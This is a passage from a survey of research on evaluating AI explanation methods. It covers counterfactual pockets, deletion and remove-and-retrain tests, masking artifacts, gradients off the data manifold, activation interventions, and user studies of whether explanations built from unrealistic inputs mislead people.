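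It seems best to decide what a counterfactual is for before filtering out artifacts. An applicant who can act immediately should know about the pocket. Someone planning over a longer period probably needs a realistic counterfactual that leaves some margin. The developer needs to see the pocket most of all, to fix it. Laugel suggests that post-hoc methods may be more useful for this kind of debugging than for explaining decisions to the people affected.

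### What queries alone can show

An auditor who can only submit inputs can sample around a suspicious counterfactual to see whether small changes reverse the prediction. With few features, the auditor can also map the region it lies in and check whether the other class surrounds that region. Mapping quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since a grid with ten values per feature needs 100 queries for two features and 10 trillion for the 13 features of the housing data.

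Even unlimited queries would not show whether the region contains a training example. Suppose two developers' classifiers return the same class at every input, including red in a small square surrounded by blue. Only the first developer's training data include a correctly labeled red example in the square, so a counterfactual there is justified only for the first classifier. No method that relies on queries alone can tell the two classifiers apart, because both give the same answer to every query.

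The size of the square doesn't show whether training data support it, because a small pocket may reflect a rare but real group of cases and a large region may contain no data. Laugel and colleagues therefore conclude that using the training examples "seems to remain necessary", although they recognize that people who need an explanation often can't get those examples. They see no satisfactory way at present to produce post-hoc explanations that are faithful to both the classifier and the data.

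The path criterion, as defined, requires the training examples themselves, but other labeled cases from the same population can help answer the broader question of whether evidence supports an answer. If an auditor finds a real red case in the square, the classifier's answer there has some support, even if that case wasn't in the training data. Finding none is weaker evidence, because a sample can easily miss a rare group.

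A developer can run the check without sharing the training data by testing each counterfactual internally and releasing only the result. It would be simpler to return the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class, which is always a justified counterfactual. But that example may be another customer's record, which the developer may not be free to disclose.

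## Experiments on image and text classifiers: masked inputs, retraining and gradients

An attribution for an image or a text ranks its pixels or words by importance, and different methods often produce different rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To choose among methods, researchers usually run a deletion test. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with gray or black, or the highest-ranked words with a placeholder, and record how far the classifier's confidence in its original answer falls. They treat a steep fall as evidence that the ranking is good. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a steep rise in confidence is evidence for the ranking.

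Both tests are still common. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores attributions on 1,000 images by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It uses two kinds of replacement because the scores can depend on that choice.

### When the mask causes the fall

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs has had no training examples with gray holes in them. Its confidence on such an image may fall because the holes removed information, or because the holes themselves shift its prediction toward another class.

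Suppose a network divides a photograph into 100 patches, ten of which show a dog. Each dog patch adds 0.4 to the log odds of "dog" and the background adds nothing, so the log odds are 4, which is a probability of 98.2%. A good ranking of the patches by importance puts the ten dog patches first. A random ranking typically has one dog patch among its first ten. The table shows the probability of "dog" after the analyst grays out the first ten patches in each ranking.

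| Ranking | Gray has no effect of its own | Each gray patch lowers the log odds by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.03% |
| Random | 97.3% | 1.2% |

In the network where gray has no effect, the test easily separates the two rankings, with a fall of 48 points for the right ranking and 1 point for the random one. In the other network the falls are 98 and 97 points, so the random ranking looks almost as good as the right one. The figure of 0.8 is an artifact, because no training image had gray patches.

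In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out half the patches of each image at random. A ResNet-50's predictions on these images were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They then ran a deletion test, removing parts of each image in the order given by four rankings: LIME explanations of the same network, of a copy trained with another seed, and of a different type of network, and a random ranking. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate.

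LIME also queries the network with masked images, so the mask affects the explanation as well as the test. Jain and colleagues repeated the LIME explanations with eight fill colors. The top-ranked patches for different colors agreed barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

### Removing pixels and training again

If the mask is the problem, one remedy is to train a network that is used to it. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

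1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under examination.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times for each method and percentage.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, since the new network has to manage without the most informative pixels.

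Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points of accuracy lost in the ordinary deletion test. A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on images altered in the same way classified 63.53% of the altered test images correctly.

The researchers tested 18 methods on three image collections. Plain gradients and two popular refinements, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random ranking at every percentage. They also did no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of several noisy copies of an image, was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the explanations before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better.

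One objection to retraining is that the new network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored, so its accuracy may not show what the original relied on. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, they conclude that either the removed pixels held nothing the network could use or other pixels hold the same information.

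This reply is more convincing for high scores than for low ones. If no retrained network can match the original without certain pixels, the original probably got some of its accuracy from them. But a low score doesn't show that a ranking is wrong. Like drop-and-relearn importance in the clinic example, ROAR can't detect that a model relies on a feature if another feature duplicates it.

An artificial example in the same paper shows how far the features a model needs can differ from the ones it uses. Four of the example's 16 features contain the signal, and all 16 contain a shared disturbance. Sara Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts the 12 signal-free features first as the worst possible. Deleting features in that order from a fitted linear model soon ruins its accuracy, whereas retrained models lose no accuracy until all 12 are gone. The fitted model depends on the signal-free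 features because it uses them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading, but the test correctly detects this dependence.

### What the shape of a mask gives away

Retraining also introduces an error. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and an accurate attribution highlights the object. Deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a gray patch where the object was. A retrained network can infer the correct side from the patch, so accuracy stays high and the accurate attribution gets a bad score.

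Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the masked image. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the test should measure: what the remaining pixels add for someone who already knows the mask. The second is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the masked image. When every deleted pixel has the same color, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals.

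Masks alone can reveal much about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from one method, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

They then filled each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. With this fill, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients went from worst to best of four variants when they deleted the most important pixels first. This casts doubt on SmoothGrad's poor result in the ROAR study, which filled deleted pixels with a constant color.

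The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. When removed pixels were filled with a constant color, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.15 if the most important pixels were removed first and 0.09 if the least important were. With the new filling, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

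### Training on masked inputs from the start

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) question whether the usual account of the confound makes sense for a single trained model. They argue that if an analyst replaces some words and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change, and that it takes a different model to test what would have happened if the masked text had been familiar.

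They think masked inputs are a problem for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the random seed and on the designer's choices. Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its prediction for a word, the analyst replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. If the model gives "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive and gives the token 90%, the word's importance is the difference, 5 percentage points. If a model trained with another seed gives the token 20%, the importance is 75 points, even though the two models may give the same output for every real word.

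Their remedy is to add a masked copy of every example during training, which keeps the label and a random 5% to 50% of the words. Across six text datasets, this reduced test accuracy by 0.7 points on average. When the researchers removed random words at test time, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

Explanation scores also changed a lot. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much a model's confidence falls when the words selected by an explanation are removed. On yes/no questions about a passage, removing sets of words found by random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by an average of 56 points, compared with 32 points for models trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues conclude that extreme confidence is easier to produce when masked inputs are unfamiliar. This resembles the result of Hein and colleagues, who searched for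 noise images that a network classified with certainty. But part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how much the models depend on the selected words. A model trained on masked text has learned to predict from whatever words remain, so removing a few should affect it less.

With this approach, unlike with ROAR, the developer can deploy the model trained on masked text, so the model being explained is the one in use. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model that someone else has already trained. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied a similar procedure to RoBERTa, a language model whose original training included masked words, and found no loss of performance on 16 datasets.

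For images, the choice of network can help. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so an analyst can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed in the order ranked by its own LIME explanations. Rankings from a copy with another seed came next, and random rankings had little effect. The transformer handled missing patches sensibly without having trained on them. Training on images with missing patches hardly changed its behavior, but it made the ResNet much less sensitive to masks.

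### What to put in the gap

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with 11 kinds of filling for the deleted pixels, including black, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filling.

Some of the disagreement between tests has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs, as their linear example shows. Suppose the model's output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, and the case has *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 5. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second, which favors methods that multiply each slope by the feature's value. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output on average by 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which favors methods that report the slope alone. The model is right everywhere, so the tests disagree only because they measure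 the effects of different changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly notes that a method which measures the effect of zeroing each word should, in theory, do best on a test that zeroes words.

Insertion tests rank the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the test. Because it starts with a blank image, about 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data. Methods therefore score well if they get the network out of that state quickly. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes insertion scores directly and reports that classifiers can be highly confident on black images without content.

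Filling the gap with realistic content, which is the same idea as conditional Shapley attribution, can restore the evidence that was deleted. Picard and colleagues illustrate this objection with a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate attribution ranks the snow first. When the analyst deletes the snow, a generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill it back in. The prediction doesn't change, so the accurate attribution fails the test.

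With text, replacing removed words with realistic ones can also add evidence for another class. A language model might complete "The film was ___" with "terrible" when the original word was "superb". This may be why Hase and colleagues found that averaging predictions over words proposed by a language model often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best simple replacement did. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less familiar, but fluent text with a different meaning would also lower accuracy.

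Picard and colleagues find that the common ways of filling masked regions either leave information in the image or make it unlike the network's training images. They propose filling the regions from an image optimized to bring the activations in the network's last internal layer close to zero. This reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

### One round of fine-tuning instead of many

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids both ROAR's heavy computation and its leak of class information. It fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on images with random parts missing, and uses that copy to evaluate every attribution method. The masks in this training don't depend on any explanation, so the network can't learn the class from their shape. During the test, F-Fidelity deletes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, never more than were missing in training.

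To check the test, they took explanations from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. Explanations with less noise should score better. The table shows the correlation between this known order and the order each test produced when it deleted important pixels. The sign is reversed from the paper's, so 1 is a perfect match and −1 is exactly backward. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions of an image.

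| Images and explanation method | Plain deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

In two of the four cases, ROAR ranked noisier explanations higher. Noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered holes, which may harm a network more than one large hole does, regardless of what fills them. The check depends on the original explanations being good, and it shows only that a test can detect added noise, which is easier than choosing between two respectable methods. The fine-tuned copy is also a different network from the original, even though it starts from the same weights.

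A simpler safeguard is to compare each deletion with a random deletion of the same size. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) does this, and also regenerates the altered input instead of retraining the model. In the dog example, the two rankings differ by 3.6 in log odds whether or not gray itself has an effect, so the comparison removes the mask's influence completely. This works because the example adds up the effects of the patches, whereas in a real network the effect of a mask can depend on which patches it covers.

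### Gradients along and off the data manifold

A plain gradient explanation needs no mask. For each pixel, it gives how fast the class score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, so it describes only the immediate neighborhood of a real image. Integrated Gradients does not stay in that neighborhood, because it averages the gradients along a path that usually starts from a black image.

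However, even the smallest change to a single pixel usually moves an image off the data manifold, and a model's accuracy on the manifold doesn't determine its slope in that direction. Suppose all the data lie on the line *x*₁ = *x*₂ and the correct score is *x*₁. Then *x*₁ + *c*(*x*₂ − *x*₁) gives the correct score on all the data for any number *c*. Its gradient is (1 − *c*, *c*), which is (1, 0) for *c* = 0, (0, 1) for *c* = 1 and (−99, 100) for *c* = 100. Raising both features by 1 always raises the score by 1, but the effect of raising one feature alone, which never happens in the data, depends on *c*.

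Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a real network's gradient lies along the manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay on the manifold. They projected the gradient at each image onto this space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. The result ranges from 0, when the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, to 1, when it lies entirely along it.

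This requires knowing the manifold, so they trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to generate a new dataset. The new images have 1,024 pixels but lie on a surface of exactly 10 dimensions. A random direction would have about √(10/1024), or 0.1, of its length along this surface. For the gradients of a classifier with over 99% accuracy, the average was 0.31, so most of a typical gradient pointed off the surface, toward changes that never occur in the data. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values raised the average to 0.40. Adversarial training, in which the network is also trained on images altered to make it misclassify them, raised the average to 0.68 for the gradient alone.

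Better accuracy does not solve the problem. The fraction rose early in training, then declined as the network kept fitting the labels. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can have zero test error while its gradient lies along the manifold for almost half the data and is perpendicular to it for almost all the rest.

The parts along the manifold looked meaningful. For an image of a 3, they gave negative weight to the strokes that would turn it into an 8, while the other parts were scattered specks. People comparing the two called the parts along the manifold more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the other parts. But a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, although it contains no information about the classifier. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

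They also found that, on the digits, ranking pixels by the tangent space alone scored better in ROAR than any of the explanation methods. This ranking comes from the images and doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can't explain what the classifier does. Evidently, a ranking can score well in ROAR by using information about the data alone.

Bordt and colleagues hold that attributions unrelated to the data aren't explanations, even if they matter greatly to the model. That seems too strict, because the slope off the manifold is a fact about the classifier, and an engineer needs to know it when someone can alter single pixels to cause an error.

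*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) explains why adversarial training helps. It proves that gradients lie approximately along the manifold when a model is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. In the example with two features, this means choosing *c* near one half, the value at which moving off the line doesn't change the score. The paper confirms the pattern for three ways of making networks robust. It also distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, so making a network robust to ever larger changes won't keep improving its gradients.

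### Replacing activations inside a network

Researchers who study a network's inner workings often replace its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, to see how the output changes. The new activations can differ from any that the later layers received in training, much as a masked image can differ from any training image. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when the original activations fill a disk of radius *r* and a new one combines coordinates from two of them. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disk at a distance of *r*√2 from the center. They also measured such departures for three common methods. Some are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute. Others activate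 pathways that the network never uses on real inputs, and these can produce the answer the researcher expected.

Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to which kind has occurred. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so they would know when an intervention used one. Among successful interventions in a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest normal activation did worse than chance at identifying those that depended on a planted pathway, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses another distance measure and marks a distant activation as a problem if it also has a large effect on the output. Liu and Chen found that distance measure inconsistent across models and tasks, and a correct intervention can also have a large effect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models,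 at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in single units of later layers. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B in one setting where the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information.

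## Studies with people: do explanations drawn from unrealistic inputs mislead their users?

Laugel and colleagues warn that an unsupported explanation could be useless or dangerous to a physician, but their experiments tested only classifiers and explanation methods, not people. In the companion paper, they list closeness to the data and a connection to a training example among the properties "a user is probably looking for", again without asking any users.

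### What would count as evidence

An explanation misleads people if it makes them worse at predicting what the model will do with new cases or at making their own decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioral value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people who decide with it and people who decide without it. If participants get 80% of cases right without an explanation and 74% with one, its value is −6 percentage points.

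It also matters whether people notice that an example is unrealistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a direct test of this with retinal images. Seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw two real images and one generated counterfactual for up to 20 seconds, and had to pick out the generated one. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

If an explanation describes a patient who could not exist, a physician who notices can ignore it. The explanation is then useless but not dangerous, unless it also makes the physician distrust a correct diagnosis. However, the physician can notice the problem only if the explanation shows the unrealistic input. A counterfactual explanation shows it because the counterfactual is itself the input. A Shapley attribution averages the model's outputs over many inputs and shows only the resulting numbers, so the physician cannot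 see which inputs were unrealistic.

To show that artifacts cause any of these effects, an experiment has to vary the artifact and keep the rest of the explanation the same.

### Fraud analysts and eight Shapley variants

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of filling in absent features in Shapley attribution while keeping the display the same. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score and the raw data for each case. They also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short sentences describing them, except in a control condition. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

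The table shows odds ratios for five of the eight variants. The clarity ratios compare each variant with the average explanation, while the accuracy and confidence ratios compare it with no explanation. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Source of the absent features' values | Clarity | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases similar in the known features (conditional) | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
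| One other case (interventional) | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| A separate draw from the data for each feature | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| An even spread over a fixed range | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Zero for every feature | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.20 |

Participants gave the highest clarity ratings to the variant that draws each absent feature separately. Its odds ratio was 1.52, so if participants called the average explanation clear 60% of the time, they would call this variant's explanations clear about 70% of the time. This variant treats the absent features as independent, so it produces stranger inputs than the interventional version, which keeps another case's values together. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that attributions true to the model may be easier for people to follow.

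The ratings don't show that people prefer unrealistic inputs, though. Spreading values evenly over a fixed range ignores the data distribution altogether, and participants found the result more confusing than average. The winning variant's small lead over the conditional one could also be due to chance, given the standard errors.

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the variant rated clearest, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If participants got 80% of cases right without an explanation, they might get between 76% and 87% right with this one. The study therefore can't rule out a modest harm or a useful benefit.

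The conditional variant, which is supposed to keep the model's inputs realistic, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% but left accuracy almost unchanged. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. However, part of the conditional result may come from poor estimates. To save time, the researchers used a neural network to approximate all the attributions. For the conditional variant, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only about 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the variant that participants found clearest.

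The study also checked whether deletion tests and other automatic measures predict how people rate an explanation. Explanations that scored better on these measures did not get higher ratings for clarity or confidence.

### Feeling that one understands

Participants in the audit never had to predict the model's answers, so their clarity ratings don't measure how well they understood it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested understanding with 200 people. Each person saw four kinds of explanation of a simple model that predicted disease risk, and judged two statements about each. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of feature importance can show that a model relies heavily on insulin, but not whether more insulin raises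 the predicted risk.

Participants understood feature importance and decision boundary maps best, but they also read the most into them. Participants who read too much into an explanation tended to be overconfident. The explanations were accurate, and the counterfactuals came from a method designed to find realistic examples, so people can misread an explanation that contains no artifact. An experiment on artifacts would have to show that artifacts increase this misreading.

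Explanations drawn from unrealistic inputs could plausibly mislead users. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that people's intuitive readings of a counterfactual can be wrong for complex models, because small changes to the counterfactual, or a further change in the same direction, may reverse the decision. In the example of the lender with a pocket, an applicant told that an income of £31,500 would be enough will probably assume that £35,000 would be too, but the lender would refuse it. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of mistake is likely, although their models, a logistic regression and a single decision tree, had no such pockets.

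In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), people also thought they understood a model less well after answering questions about it. They had seen Shapley explanations of loan risk, 40 of them in a supervised study and 107 in an online one. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people rated a transparent explanation, which shows how the algorithm works, as easier to understand than a Shapley explanation, but they scored higher on a test with the Shapley explanation.

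Studies that collect only ratings miss this difference. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's explanations to charts raised perceived understanding and trust among 128 participants, but someone who had misread the charts could have given the same ratings.

### Closest and plausible counterfactuals in an alien zoo

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared how people used two kinds of counterfactual in an online game. In each of 12 rounds, players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree converted each choice into a growth factor between 0 and 2, which multiplied the size of the pack. After every second round, players saw a counterfactual, meaning a choice that would have given a better result. One group saw the counterfactual closest to their own choice, while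 the other saw a "plausible" one, which had to come from the tree's training data.

The closest group did better than the plausible group, although the researchers had expected the plausible group to learn more. They recruited 100 people and, after checks for inattention and careless answers, analyzed 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The closest group's packs were larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Over the whole game, the average difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

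The late gap could have come from small differences in feeding that built up over the rounds, without the closest group suddenly understanding the game. Each round multiplies the result of the previous one, so a pack of ten aliens that grows by a factor of 1.2 each round reaches 62 after ten rounds, while one that grows by a factor of 1.3 reaches 138.

When the researchers asked which plants mattered, both groups were right about roughly three of the five. The plausible group identified both the relevant and the irrelevant plants better than chance, while the closest group did so only for the irrelevant ones. The groups rated the feedback almost equally helpful on average (3.70 and 3.64). So the players who fed the aliens better did not describe the rule better or find their explanations more helpful.

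The experiment provides little evidence about artifacts, because the game had hardly any. The model was a single decision tree, so it had no pockets. It learned from a sample of a dataset that contained every combination of plants equally often, so a closest counterfactual could be missing from the sample but not outside the support. The main difference between the groups was probably how far the counterfactuals were from the players' own choices. The plausible ones were farther, and Kuhl and colleagues suggest that these larger differences were harder to learn from.

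The tree also determined how the aliens fared, so its answers were correct by definition. The players were therefore more like loan applicants who can reapply to the same model than like patients, whose health a model can predict wrongly.

Kuhl and colleagues chose an invented world so that differences in prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results. This suits a study of how people learn, but it meant that no player could recognize an odd combination of alien plants the way a physician could recognize an impossible patient. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes experiments that vary prior knowledge by using a familiar or an unfamiliar domain. Participants see counterfactual or causal explanations, rate how helpful they are, and then predict the system's decisions in new cases. None of these experiments compares realistic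 with unrealistic explanations.

### Later experiments, and the case for realistic examples

No direct replication of Kuhl and colleagues' comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, but some recent experiments are relevant. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value for each feature, with ones that give a range. Ranges, like Maragno's robust counterfactuals, rule out small pockets, so the comparison is relevant to the question of artifacts.

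In the study, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Some received no explanation, and the others received importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The single-value group's improvement fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.08). The abstract describes ranges as clearly superior, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant.

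Participants then had to predict the model's estimates for new houses, and no group did significantly better than the others. The ranges may have helped by making people rely more on the model. When people could choose between the model's estimate and their own, those who had seen ranges chose the model's more often than the control group did, and the model's estimates tended to be more accurate. When the researchers hid three of each house's ten features, people who had seen ranges no longer relied on the model more than the control group did.

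Most of the findings in favor of realistic examples are about people's ratings. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes earlier work in which people judged model-generated counterfactuals to be more realistic and typical than examples whose values were drawn at random from the training data, so people can evidently notice some unrealistic combinations. In *GANterfactual*, medical non-experts were more satisfied with generated counterfactual images than with maps of the important pixels, but the two kinds of explanation differ in format as well as realism.

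In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, a counterfactual's distance from the training data had almost no correlation with its perceived quality (between −0.1 and 0.1). However, the method that generated the counterfactuals steers toward typical examples, so the sample may have included few very unrealistic ones.

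One measure did correlate with the ratings, at 0.31. It compares a counterfactual's distance to training examples of its own class with its distance to examples of other classes, so it is related to whether the data support the classifier's answer. Liedeker and colleagues treat higher ratings as better, but their printed scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed it before the analysis, the correlation means people liked better-supported counterfactuals less.

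People don't always prefer the smallest change either. In the pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual selected for closeness to the original input in only 64% of cases.

Results conflict on how much counterfactuals without artifacts help people. The first study with the alien game, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), found that closest counterfactuals helped players more than no explanation did. But *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment with a simulated app for insulin advice in which counterfactuals did not improve people's predictions. If an explanation doesn't help, an artifact can't take away much benefit, though it could still lead someone to a wrong decision.

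### Testing the physician example

No field study appears to have shown that an explanation drawn from a region without training data harmed anyone. This is only weak evidence that such explanations are safe, because the harm would be hard to trace. A hospital might record the diagnosis and the explanation, but probably not the thousands of artificial patients used to compute the explanation.

A controlled experiment would be easier. Researchers could train a diagnostic classifier, find its pockets with an audit like Laugel's, and randomly assign physicians to see one of two counterfactuals for the same patient. Both would be equally far from the patient and look the same on the screen, but only one would be justified. The physicians would then choose a treatment, predict the classifier's answers for similar patients, and say whether the counterfactual could be a real person. The study would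 need about 290 independent decisions per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct decisions from 80% to 70%, and more if each physician decided several cases.
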